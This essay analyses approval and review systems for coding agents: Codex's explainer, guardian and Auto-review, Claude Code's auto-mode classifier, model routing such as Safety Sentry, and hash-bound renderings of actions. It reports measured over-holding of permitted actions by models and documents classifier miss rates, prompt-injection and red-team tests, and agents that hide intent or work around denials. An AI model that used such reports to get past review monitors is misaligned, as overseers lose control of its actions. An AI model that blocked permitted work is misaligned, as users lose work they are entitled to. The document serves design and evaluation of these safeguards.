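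The log needs separate entries for the explanation and the user's decision, linked by a shared identifier. If a single entry reads "user approved deletion of build output", the model's description becomes the official record of the action, and whatever the model left out is missing from the record too. Separate entries also let a team measure how often users approve commands rated high-risk, and how the approval rate changes when the explainer is unavailable.

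### A decision function without an explanation

In Codex, the model's assessment was a variable in the same function that decided whether to run the command again. Nothing used it for that purpose, but a developer could have added a line that did. The following pseudocode makes such a change harder:

```
decide(action, rules):                    # fixed code, no model call
    try: return rules.check(action)       # ALLOW, ASK or DENY
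    on error: return DENY

explain(action):                          # returns text for the screen
    try:
        note = model(facts(action), tools = none, time_limit = 5 s)
        check_format_and_length(note)
    on error: note = "No explanation available"
    log_explanation(action.id, note)
    return note

ask_person(action):                       # returns ALLOW or DENY only
    screen = open_prompt(action.exact_text)
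    in background: screen.add(explain(action))
    return screen.wait_for_button(if_no_answer = DENY)

handle(proposal, rules):
    action = frozen_copy(proposal)
    verdict = decide(action, rules)
    if verdict == ASK: verdict = ask_person(action)
    log_decision(action.id, verdict)
    if verdict == ALLOW: execute(action)
```

`decide` takes an action and a set of rules, and finishes before the explanation exists. `handle`, which starts the execution, never receives the explanation, because `ask_person` returns only the button the reviewer pressed. To make the verdict depend on the model's text, a developer would have to change what one of these functions accepts or returns, and colleagues reviewing the code would probably notice. The frozen copy serves the same purpose as the snapshot in *Agent-First Tool API*.

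The `rules` can be simple. Under OpenAI's current rules for Codex, the start of a command determines whether running it outside the sandbox is allowed, triggers an approval prompt or is forbidden. Replacing `ask_person` with a model call would roughly reproduce the model that OpenAI later added to approve actions at the sandbox boundary.

The pseudocode opens the approval prompt before the explanation is ready, so a fast reviewer may answer without seeing the explanation. The log should also record when the explanation appeared on screen. Otherwise, an auditor might assume the reviewer had read a warning that appeared only after they answered.

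An explanation can still affect decisions indirectly, for example through saved approvals. By December 2025, Codex's approval requests could include a proposed allow rule based on the beginning of the command. If a reassuring explanation persuades the reviewer to accept the rule, `decide` will allow later commands that match it without anyone reviewing them. The explanation then affects those decisions through `rules`, even though it was never passed to `decide` as an argument. Logging the explanation with the saved rule would at least show where the rule came from.

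Some gates, like the policies of Kaptein and colleagues, consider the agent's earlier steps. If the program adds the explainer's call to that history, the gate can react to it, so the program should record the call separately. Limiting a function's arguments also doesn't stop its code from reading shared memory. For stronger separation, the explainer can run as its own process, with permission to send text to the screen and its log but not to the gate or the executor.

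### The removal and what it shows

*Commit graph* (2025), a list of changes to the Codex code, dates the removal to 10 December 2025. Traut's only stated reason in the removal notice is that the feature "received lukewarm reception during internal testing". Traut doesn't say how many people tested it, what they disliked, or whether anyone measured its effect on their decisions.

The testers may have been reacting to faults in this version. According to Traut's notes in *codex-protocol* (2025), a bug kept the feature out of the editor extension until a fix on 1 November. The timeouts began later that month. Traut blamed "recent model updates" without naming them, but he may have meant the new default Codex models that OpenAI's changelog lists on 13 and 18 November. If the timeouts began on 13 November, the explainer was failing most of the time for 12 of its 47 days. It was removed only 15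 days after the fix.

Technical faults probably don't explain everything. The 1 November changes also removed the risk categories, because of feedback that they weren't very useful and that "less is more". Some testers had evidently seen the explanations and wanted less of them. Even when the explainer worked, waiting up to 15 seconds for a prompt would have been annoying.

People who test a coding agent inside OpenAI can probably read most shell commands, so they need an explainer less than the Cursor user who asked for one. Their reaction is some evidence that experienced developers didn't want this feature in this form, but weak evidence about users who cannot read the commands.

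Popularity is also a poor measure of whether an explainer works, because one that makes people stop and look at a second directory may annoy them more than one that reassures them. OpenAI could have compared approvals of commands rated high with approvals of other commands if enough users had telemetry switched on, but Traut reports no such comparison.

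## The case for letting a model decide

Three months after removing the explainer from Codex, OpenAI added a model that answers approval requests in the user's place. Anthropic went further and made a model the default reviewer in Claude Code. Both companies argue that a model reviewer protects users better than approval prompts do.

### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that paid testers in a controlled study stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the company's classifier did. A reviewer who reads every prompt might do better than a model, but most prompts don't go to such a reviewer.

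Many users also get rid of the prompts, so for them the alternative to review by a model is no review. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands, often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had rules allowing every command beginning with `python`. A Python program can delete a shared cache as easily as `rm` can.

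The companies also see an advantage in giving the model a narrow job. Developers optimise an agent to finish tasks, which, according to Trębacz and colleagues, creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewing model only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. Its developers can test it on a thousand labelled actions, find the kind it gets wrong, change its instructions and test it again. Nobody can do this with every person who clicks "approve". Developers can't guarantee that the model's decisions will be reproducible, as Kaptein and colleagues want, but they can measure its error rate.

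### Codex's guardian and its risk score

OpenAI called its first approving model the guardian. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, dates it to March 2026. The code in *Add guardian approval MVP* kept the existing rules for which actions needed approval, but had Codex send the requests to the guardian if the user had switched the feature on.

The guardian was a second agent that ran in a read-only sandbox and could not ask for more permissions. It received the proposed action, the reason for any retry and a shortened transcript. Fixed code gave priority to the user's messages, because these show what the user authorized, and then added up to 40 recent entries from the agent and its tools. Tool output had its own size limit, so a long error log could not push the conversation out of the transcript.

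The guardian returned a risk level, a score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. Fixed code then applied one rule:

approve if score < 80, otherwise deny

The system blocked the action whenever the guardian failed. It treated a crash, an unreadable answer or a wait of more than 90 seconds as a score of 100. This was necessary because, unlike Codex's earlier explainer, the guardian made the decision without a person to review it.

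The threshold is fixed, but a model produces the score, so the decision still depends on the model. The cleanup command, `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache`, reaches outside the workspace, but under the guardian's instructions that alone did not justify a high risk rating. Destructive actions counted as risky when they were "highly likely to cause material damage", and an explicit request from the user for the exact target lowered the risk. A developer who asked only for more disk space has not made such a request, so the guardian would have had to estimate how much losing the cache would matter. If it had given the command a score of 60, Codex would have deleted the cache.

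### From the guardian to Auto-review

OpenAI released the guardian's successor, Auto-review, in late April 2026. Its policy treats risk and authorization separately, whereas the guardian combined them in a single score. According to OpenAI, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy denies critical-risk actions even if the user has authorized them.

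According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. The reviewer does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, such as inspecting the shared cache's contents, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

The reviewer's input includes tool outputs, so the reviewer could read the same out-of-date note about the cache as the agent. AWS warns about this shared source of error. The guardian's instructions addressed it by classifying the transcript as untrusted evidence, but that protection depends on the model following them.

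When Auto-review denies an action, Codex returns the rationale to the agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent must either continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. If Auto-review denied the cleanup command, the agent could leave the cache alone and tell the developer how much space it had freed. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

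A user who disagrees with a denial can pick the action from a list and approve one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. This reverses the roles in human approval, since the person advises and the model decides. The user can usually still leave the mode or run the command by hand.

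Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without Auto-review, the user would have been asked 720 times.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that applies fixed rules before it consults a classifier model. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, since version control lets the user inspect them later. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules that could let an agent run arbitrary code, such as the one for `python`. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier.

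Anthropic gives its classifier much less input than OpenAI gives Auto-review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. It therefore can't base its decision on the note about the cache or on the agent's argument that deleting the cache is safe. A separate check scans tool outputs for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

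Because of this independence, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. But when Anthropic tested adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

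The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same input and can allow the action. The default instructions contain more than twenty block rules, followed by exceptions and then a check of what the user authorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion.

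By these rules, the classifier should block the cleanup command, because the developer asked only for disk space and the agent did not create the shared cache. The agent would receive the reason and could propose only `rm -rf ./build`. A careful human reviewer would have reached the same result, but the approval request would have interrupted them.

Anthropic has since added hard denies for actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets outside. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A model still judges whether an action belongs to the category, so hard denies are less fixed than the name suggests.

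Claude Code falls back to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and developers using Anthropic's API initially had to opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this default to every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team the following week, extending model approval to users who are not programmers.

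### Measured misses

OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that people would approve, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The share of dangerous actions that a model allows is therefore a better measure of safety.

| System and cases | Tester | Dangerous cases missed |
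|---|---|---|
| Auto-review: synthetic actions beyond the user's request | OpenAI | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injection, three categories | OpenAI | 0.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injection, all categories, including deletions | OpenAI | 9.8% |
| Auto mode: 52 real actions beyond the user's request | Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
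| Auto mode: synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |

The rows use different cases, so they can't be used to rank the two products. Trębacz and colleagues also say that most of the missed cases in the wider prompt-injection test were not very serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer's judgement.

The 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic cases in the table, actions that an agent had attempted in employees' sessions. That is about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted some of these misses to reduce false alarms. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. Adding the second pass cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%.

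In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, if the developer had written "clean up whatever you can", the classifier might have treated that as permission to delete the shared cache. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

In *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, auto mode allowed every tool call the researchers tested when they put the instruction for the call in the user's message. An approving model that respects the user's authorization will give limited protection against the user's own careless requests.

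Over two weeks of work with Anthropic, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic is unlikely to have only patched individual examples, since auto mode also improved on the unseen attacks. Apollo built the attacks to find failures, so the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

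### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used either manual approval or auto mode. Its safety pipeline had flagged all of these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm (7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

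These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1,000 of 10,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. The reported rates would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. Users also chose their mode, and people who approve manually may do so because they work on riskier systems. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

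Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, so there was almost nothing left for it to prevent.

The Codex results from the same test show more about what review can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox, which may account for part of the drop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

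Outside researchers have also tested auto mode. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) describes a stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues with 128 prompts covering 253 state-changing actions. The main finding was that auto mode blocked too few unsafe actions. The researchers deliberately left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear, so they tested the classifier where consent is hardest to judge. Most of the misses that Anthropic itself found were also in such cases. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes auto mode in a comparison of approval systems, but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it tests Anthropic's rules and prompt without an Anthropic model.

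### Willison's objection and the developers' reply

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worries about the dangerous commands that still get through. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, 11% of dangerous commands did. If misses were independent, an agent that proposed six dangerous commands would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the classifier (1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50).

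Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and describes one kind of attack he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For example, if the agent could read the shared cache but not delete it, no person or model would have to judge the cleanup command correctly.

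The developers concede much of this. OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee and should complement good sandbox design. In OpenAI's own tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, which could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

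Anthropic replies that the value of a 17% miss rate depends on the alternative. It considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who has switched permission checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers rely on).

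That advice puts Anthropic fairly close to the people who want a model only to explain. Both accept that a person should be responsible for the most consequential actions, but they disagree about how many actions those are. However, users can follow the advice only if they know in advance that a session will involve something important. A developer who asks the agent to free up disk space has little reason to leave auto mode, because the shared cache doesn't come up until the agent mentions it.

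The error rate per action also leaves out how many actions an agent takes. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption. A classifier that halves the share of dangerous actions missed will not reduce total harm if agents attempt twice as many dangerous actions.

Both developers compare a model with people responding to existing prompts. Neither reports comparing a model with people who receive only a few prompts, each with a good explanation or a rendering of the action. Their evidence is therefore strong against frequent, uninformative prompts but weaker against human approval itself.

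### A model that decides when to ask

A model can also sort actions and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trained a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask a person or refuse. Its inputs are the task, the agent's previous steps, the proposed action and any stored user preferences.

The model assigns a probability to each choice: p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If refuse is the most likely, the system refuses. Otherwise it calculates

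q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.2 for refuse. Then q is 0.625, so the system runs the action at τ = 0.5 but asks a person at τ = 0.68. An operator can raise the threshold for a password manager and lower it for a ticketing system without retraining the model.

Chen and colleagues collected actions from real, self-hosted office applications and added cases from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. On 1,436 test cases, Safety Sentry chose the right option 91.0% of the time. It asked instead of executing in 5.05% of the cases where it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of the actions it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, was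 right 72.7% of the time.

Part of that lead probably comes from training on the researchers' own labelling scheme, which the other models had not learned. On an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of training, the lead shrank from 18 points to less than five (85.4% against 80.8%). Safety Sentry's share of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5%, and it executed 7.7% of the actions it should have asked about.

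These rates could still cut the number of prompts sharply. Suppose that, of 1,000 actions, 950 are routine and 50 need a person's answer. At the original error rates, the reviewer would get about 48 unnecessary prompts and 48 necessary ones, and two or three actions that needed an answer would run without a prompt. At the email service's rates, there would be about 157 unnecessary prompts and 46 necessary ones. Nearly a quarter of the prompts would then be necessary, compared with one in twenty if every action triggered a prompt.

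Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings on a simpler choice, whether to proceed with an action or hold it for review, in 106 workplace scenarios. The models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded, but wrongly allowed only 1.0% of those that needed a hold.

Many errors involved actions that resembled a well-known disaster. In one scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices although a legal check has found the calculation method unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the action. In a mirrored scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm its legal basis and the recipient's case. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations still held it.

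These rates depend partly on who decides the right answer. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three human raters, the share of wrongly held actions rose to 41.1% and the share of wrongly allowed ones fell to 0.36%. They also note that the cases where the right answer was to proceed may have been harder. The models read descriptions of actions and did not carry them out.

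GPT-5.5 performed quite differently on the two benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' test, it executed 27.5% of the actions it should have asked about. In SteerBench-Work, it wrongly allowed only one of 50 actions and wrongly held about 30% of the others. Chen and colleagues' "ask" cases leave the user's intent or the target unclear, while SteerBench-Work supplies enough evidence to settle each case. A model can evidently act too readily when information is missing and hold too many actions when it is complete, so a designer would need to test it on the actions it will sort.

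Routing also gives the model influence over the prompts people still see. When Safety Sentry sends an action to a person, it writes a reason and a question, and these can fail to mention the shared cache, just as an explainer's description can.

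## The case for showing the action itself

An agent, an explainer and a model that routes actions can all fail to mention the shared cache. Some designers therefore want the approval prompt to show a display that fixed code generates from the pending action, so that the reviewer approves that instead of relying on text written by a model.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) notes that security researchers have shown that approval text can misdescribe the action that runs. The argument also holds without an attacker, because a model that judged the second directory unimportant could honestly summarize the action as "Deletes build output to free disk space."

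### What you see is what you sign

The same problem arose earlier with digital signatures. Someone who signs a contract on a computer signs a string of bits, and a program determines how those bits look on the screen. If the screen shows one price and the file contains another, the signature covers a price the signer never saw. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of Cryptomathic named the remedy "What You See Is What You Sign." Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* defines the term to mean that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that the signer can only sign a document nobody has tampered with.

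Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees bits. The signer sees one representation of them and the recipient may see another. Their proposed requirement is

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where F_S is everything the signer's system does to display the document, F_V is the same for the person who later verifies it, and ≡ means that the two displays have the same meaning. The displays need not look identical. A faxed order is still valid at poor quality if the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous.

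This criticism also applies to agents. Reviewers can only see a representation of an action, not "the action itself", so the designer has to choose which component produces that representation.

Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, consider signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether such a machine is intact. Their method applies directly only to plain ASCII documents. A shell command is also plain text, but its effects depend on the programs and files it names, so displaying `./cleanup.sh` exactly reveals almost nothing about what will happen.

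Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, have their own screens so that users don't have to trust what the computer displays. Ledger's *Clear-signing* describes how a secure chip parses the transaction, and the device shows a summary on its screen and then signs the original bytes. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) points out that if the details are missing, users are trusting their workstation to send the wallet a harmless transaction. The industry calls this blind signing.

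A wallet can only display what it can decode. Ledger's *How to integrate Clear Signing into your wallet* explains that the software looks up a descriptor for each contract (the blockchain program that the transaction calls) and uses it to show fields such as the recipient and the amount, but someone has to supply that descriptor first. For applications without this support, users may have to enable blind signing, and Ledger's *Enable Blind Signing* acknowledges that they will probably want to use some of these applications anyway.

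Under European payment rules, when a customer approves a remote payment, the approval code must be linked to the amount and payee the customer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses these rules as a model for agents.

### Four conditions for an approval

Weng adapts these ideas to coding agents and calls the resulting property Consent Integrity. It requires a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts every consequential action. A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions:

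- **Truthful rendering:** The mediator computes what the reviewer sees from the action, not from the agent's narration.
- **Faithfulness:** The rendering includes the facts that matter for security. Weng lists network connections and their destinations, running code fetched from the network, reading credentials, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the workspace.
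- **Trusted path:** The reviewer sees the rendering and answers it through a channel that the agent can neither draw on nor answer.
- **Binding to execution:** The approval covers only the action that the reviewer saw, and no other action can run under it.

Weng's prototype enforces the binding with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. In practice, different data produces a different hash. The mediator converts the action to a standard form and stores its hash with the approval. Before execution, it recomputes the hash and stops if the two differ. If the reviewer approved `rm -rf ./build` and the executor received `rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache`, nothing would run. The prototype blocked all three substituted actions in Weng's test, which Weng describes as a check that the code is correct, not as an empirical finding.

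A hash of the command covers its text, but not the contents of the directories it names. If a colleague's job saves new results in the shared cache while the reviewer is reading the prompt, the hash still matches and `rm` deletes those results too. The agent software OpenClaw binds an approval to more of the context, including the exact arguments, the working directory and, where present, the environment settings. For scripts, it also tries to bind the approval to one local file, and it refuses to run the command if that file has since changed. Its documentation calls this file binding "best-effort".

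Faithfulness is the condition that no system can fully meet. A wallet transaction needs only a little decoding to be readable, but the mediator receives an agent's action as a low-level event, such as the start of a program, and has to work out what that program will do. Weng's prototype can partly do this. Given `./cleanup.sh`, it would open the script and analyse the contents, while Codex's explainer received only the command. But if the script starts a compiled program of unknown origin, the prototype can't determine the effects.

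Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee that depends on the mediator's analyser. The rendering must include every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify an action, the rendering must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The target is zero silent approval bypasses, which are cases where a security-relevant action runs without the mediator displaying the relevant fact or flagging the action.

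A mediator that meets Weng's standard shows the gap in its analysis, which is an advantage over a language-model explainer. A model can misread a command and still describe it fluently, and the reviewer has no way to tell that description from a correct one.

### Silent passes and excess prompts

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It asks for approval when it finds a specific danger or can't classify the action, and lets everything else run. Weng tested it on two public catalogues that other people had written for other purposes. GTFOBins documents ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages gives examples of their normal use.

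| Result | Documented abuses (1,330 commands) | Normal use (28,798 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but about two-thirds of those flags only marked the command as uninspectable. That label was more common among normal commands than among abuses, so it gives a reviewer no reason to suspect a command. A flag for a specific danger is much better evidence, since it appeared more than three times as often among abuses as among normal commands.

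Of the 133 commands that passed silently (10.0%), 85 wrote to scratch directories such as `/tmp`, which the analyser doesn't count as outside the workspace. Another 19 wrote files inside the workspace that could do harm only if a later step used them, and eight were basic operations such as creating a directory. Weng regards the remaining 21 as real gaps in the analysis.

Both headline figures depend on the prototype's trust list, the list of programs that may run without a prompt unless the analyser finds a specific danger. All the silent passes used programs on the list, and most of the normal commands marked uninspectable used programs missing from it. If a designer adds a file-compression program to the list, routine compression no longer triggers prompts, but neither does any harmful use of that program that the analyser fails to recognise. An empty list would bring silent passes close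 to zero but make nearly every command uninspectable.

Weng concludes that a mediator that only analyses commands as they arrive can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it. Silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0% when Weng extended the prototype to recognise more writes outside the workspace, detect more ways of reading credentials and look inside nested shell commands. Weng compares this work to a treadmill, because new programs and new uses keep appearing. Descriptors like those for wallets might reduce the number of uninspectable commands, but someone would have to write and maintain them for a great many programs. The examples in tldr-pages alone cover 6,503 tools.

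The 87.0% figure probably overstates the problem for any one developer. The catalogue includes thousands of specialised tools, while an agent in a typical project mostly runs the same few programs, which the developer could add to the list. A sandbox would also reduce the number of commands that need analysis, since most of the actions in OpenAI's internal snapshot stayed inside one. Without such measures, an agent that ran 200 commands would cause about 192 prompts at the rate in Weng's test, and reviewers may not stay attentive through that many.

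### Parts that Weng assumed

The prototype includes the analyser, the renderer and the binding. The guarantee depends on the trusted path and on intercepting every action, both of which Weng specifies but doesn't build. If the agent can reach the disk without going through the mediator, comparing hashes achieves nothing. The trusted path is also hard to provide in a terminal, where the agent's output and the approval prompt may share a window. Weng considers it strongest on a separate channel, such as another device.

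Weng tested the prototype on lists of commands and on a scripted stand-in for an agent. The tests included no commercial agent and no human participants, so they show which commands the code flags but not whether a reviewer would make better decisions with it.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built the missing parts for an agent that operates a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, fixed code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. The browser displays them in its own interface, which the web page can't alter, and makes refusal the default. As the request leaves, the code compares the recipient and amount with the approved values and stops the request if they differ.

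In a test with 24 scenarios and several models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without an approval step, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, slightly fewer than the 80% they completed without an approval step.

However, the reviewer was a script that refused every action the card marked as elevated risk. A tired or hurried person might approve some of them. The 0% shows that the software flagged or stopped the attacks the agents attempted, but not that people would have refused them. Web forms also suit this method because they often have separate fields for the recipient and the amount. A shell command has no such fields, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

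### The cleanup command as a rendering

Weng's prototype puts the danger first and the actual command below it. If the workspace is `/home/dana/app`, a rendering of the cleanup command in that layout could look like this:

```
!! PERMANENTLY DELETES 2 DIRECTORIES
   /home/dana/app/build       inside the workspace
   /home/dana/shared-cache    OUTSIDE THE WORKSPACE
actual command:
   rm -rf ./build ../shared-cache
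```

The explainer's sentence was "Deletes build output to free disk space". The rendering includes the cache because the code lists every path that `rm` receives. It also states why the gate requires approval, which the explainer's sentence omitted. The reviewer can understand the rendering without knowing what `..` means.

However, the rendering doesn't give the command's purpose, which the explainer's sentence does. Neither mentions that other projects may use the cache. The reviewer can guess this from the word "shared", but if the directory had been called `data2`, the rendering would be just as accurate and much less helpful. Fixed code could add each directory's size and when it last changed. A directory that changed two minutes ago is probably in use, and a reviewer could work that out without a model's help.

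The comparison favours the rendering partly because `rm` is an easy case. In many projects, a developer can delete the compiled output with `make clean`, which follows a recipe in a separate file. If the prototype couldn't resolve that recipe, it would mark the command uninspectable, whereas a model that had read the file might give a correct and useful description.

### Accurate but not understood

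A reviewer may read an accurate rendering and still not understand what is at stake. Weng leaves this problem out of scope and guarantees only that the display matches the action, which is also all that a hardware wallet guarantees.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt. Each volunteer answered 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated restrictions the user had set for the task.

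| Approval prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

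Of these changes, adding the exact arguments is the most similar to adding a rendering. It seems to have helped, but volunteers still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues didn't analyse this difference statistically, and with only 20 people per version, it could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. They describe the whole study as exploratory.

Poor comprehension can't explain all the remaining errors. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps. In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient after filling the file with data the user wanted to keep private. Even a perfect rendering of the request would show the right file and recipient. The cleanup command could have the same problem, since its rendering would not include an earlier message from the developer asking to keep the cache.

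Fixed code can supply some of the context that people want from an explainer. The version with the best results quotes the user's restriction word for word, shows the exact action and states the combined effect, for example that the agent built the attachment from private records. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement. A monitor produces the statement by tracking which files the agent derived from which others, without calling a language model.

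The evidence for the statement itself is weaker than the table suggests. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the statement approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who had the same facts in a log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The volunteers also saw only correct statements. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so in real use the statement would sometimes be missing or incomplete.

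### A rendering first, with an explanation below

A designer can also combine the two approaches by starting the prompt with the rendering and putting a model's explanation below it, with a label such as "Written by a model, not checked". Weng would similarly allow the agent's own narration if it is clearly labelled as untrusted text.

Under this arrangement, a reviewer of the cleanup command sees both directories before reading the explanation, which adds the purpose. If the explanation leaves out the cache, the reviewer can spot the omission on the same screen.

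Showing reviewers a rendering of the action works only if they base their decision on it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who always believes the agent's text when it is on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the whole approval prompt, and just as often when the prompt contained an accurate rendering with the agent's text in a box marked untrusted. Removing the box lowered the rate to 5%. When 15 language models acted as approvers instead, removing the box changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

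Neither result is evidence about people. The simulated approver was designed to ignore the label, and the language models may read every field more carefully than a person would. The box also contained the agent's own account, whereas an explainer that works from the command is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Only experiments with human reviewers can show how strongly an explanation influences them when an accurate rendering of the action appears above it.

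In the meantime, a designer can limit the risk by hiding the explanation until the reviewer asks for it, as Claude Code once did with Ctrl+E. A reviewer who understands the rendering then never has to read the explanation. Fixed code could also discard any explanation that doesn't mention every path in the rendering, which would rule out "Deletes build output to free disk space." This is a simple form of the read-back check that Handschuh and colleagues describe.

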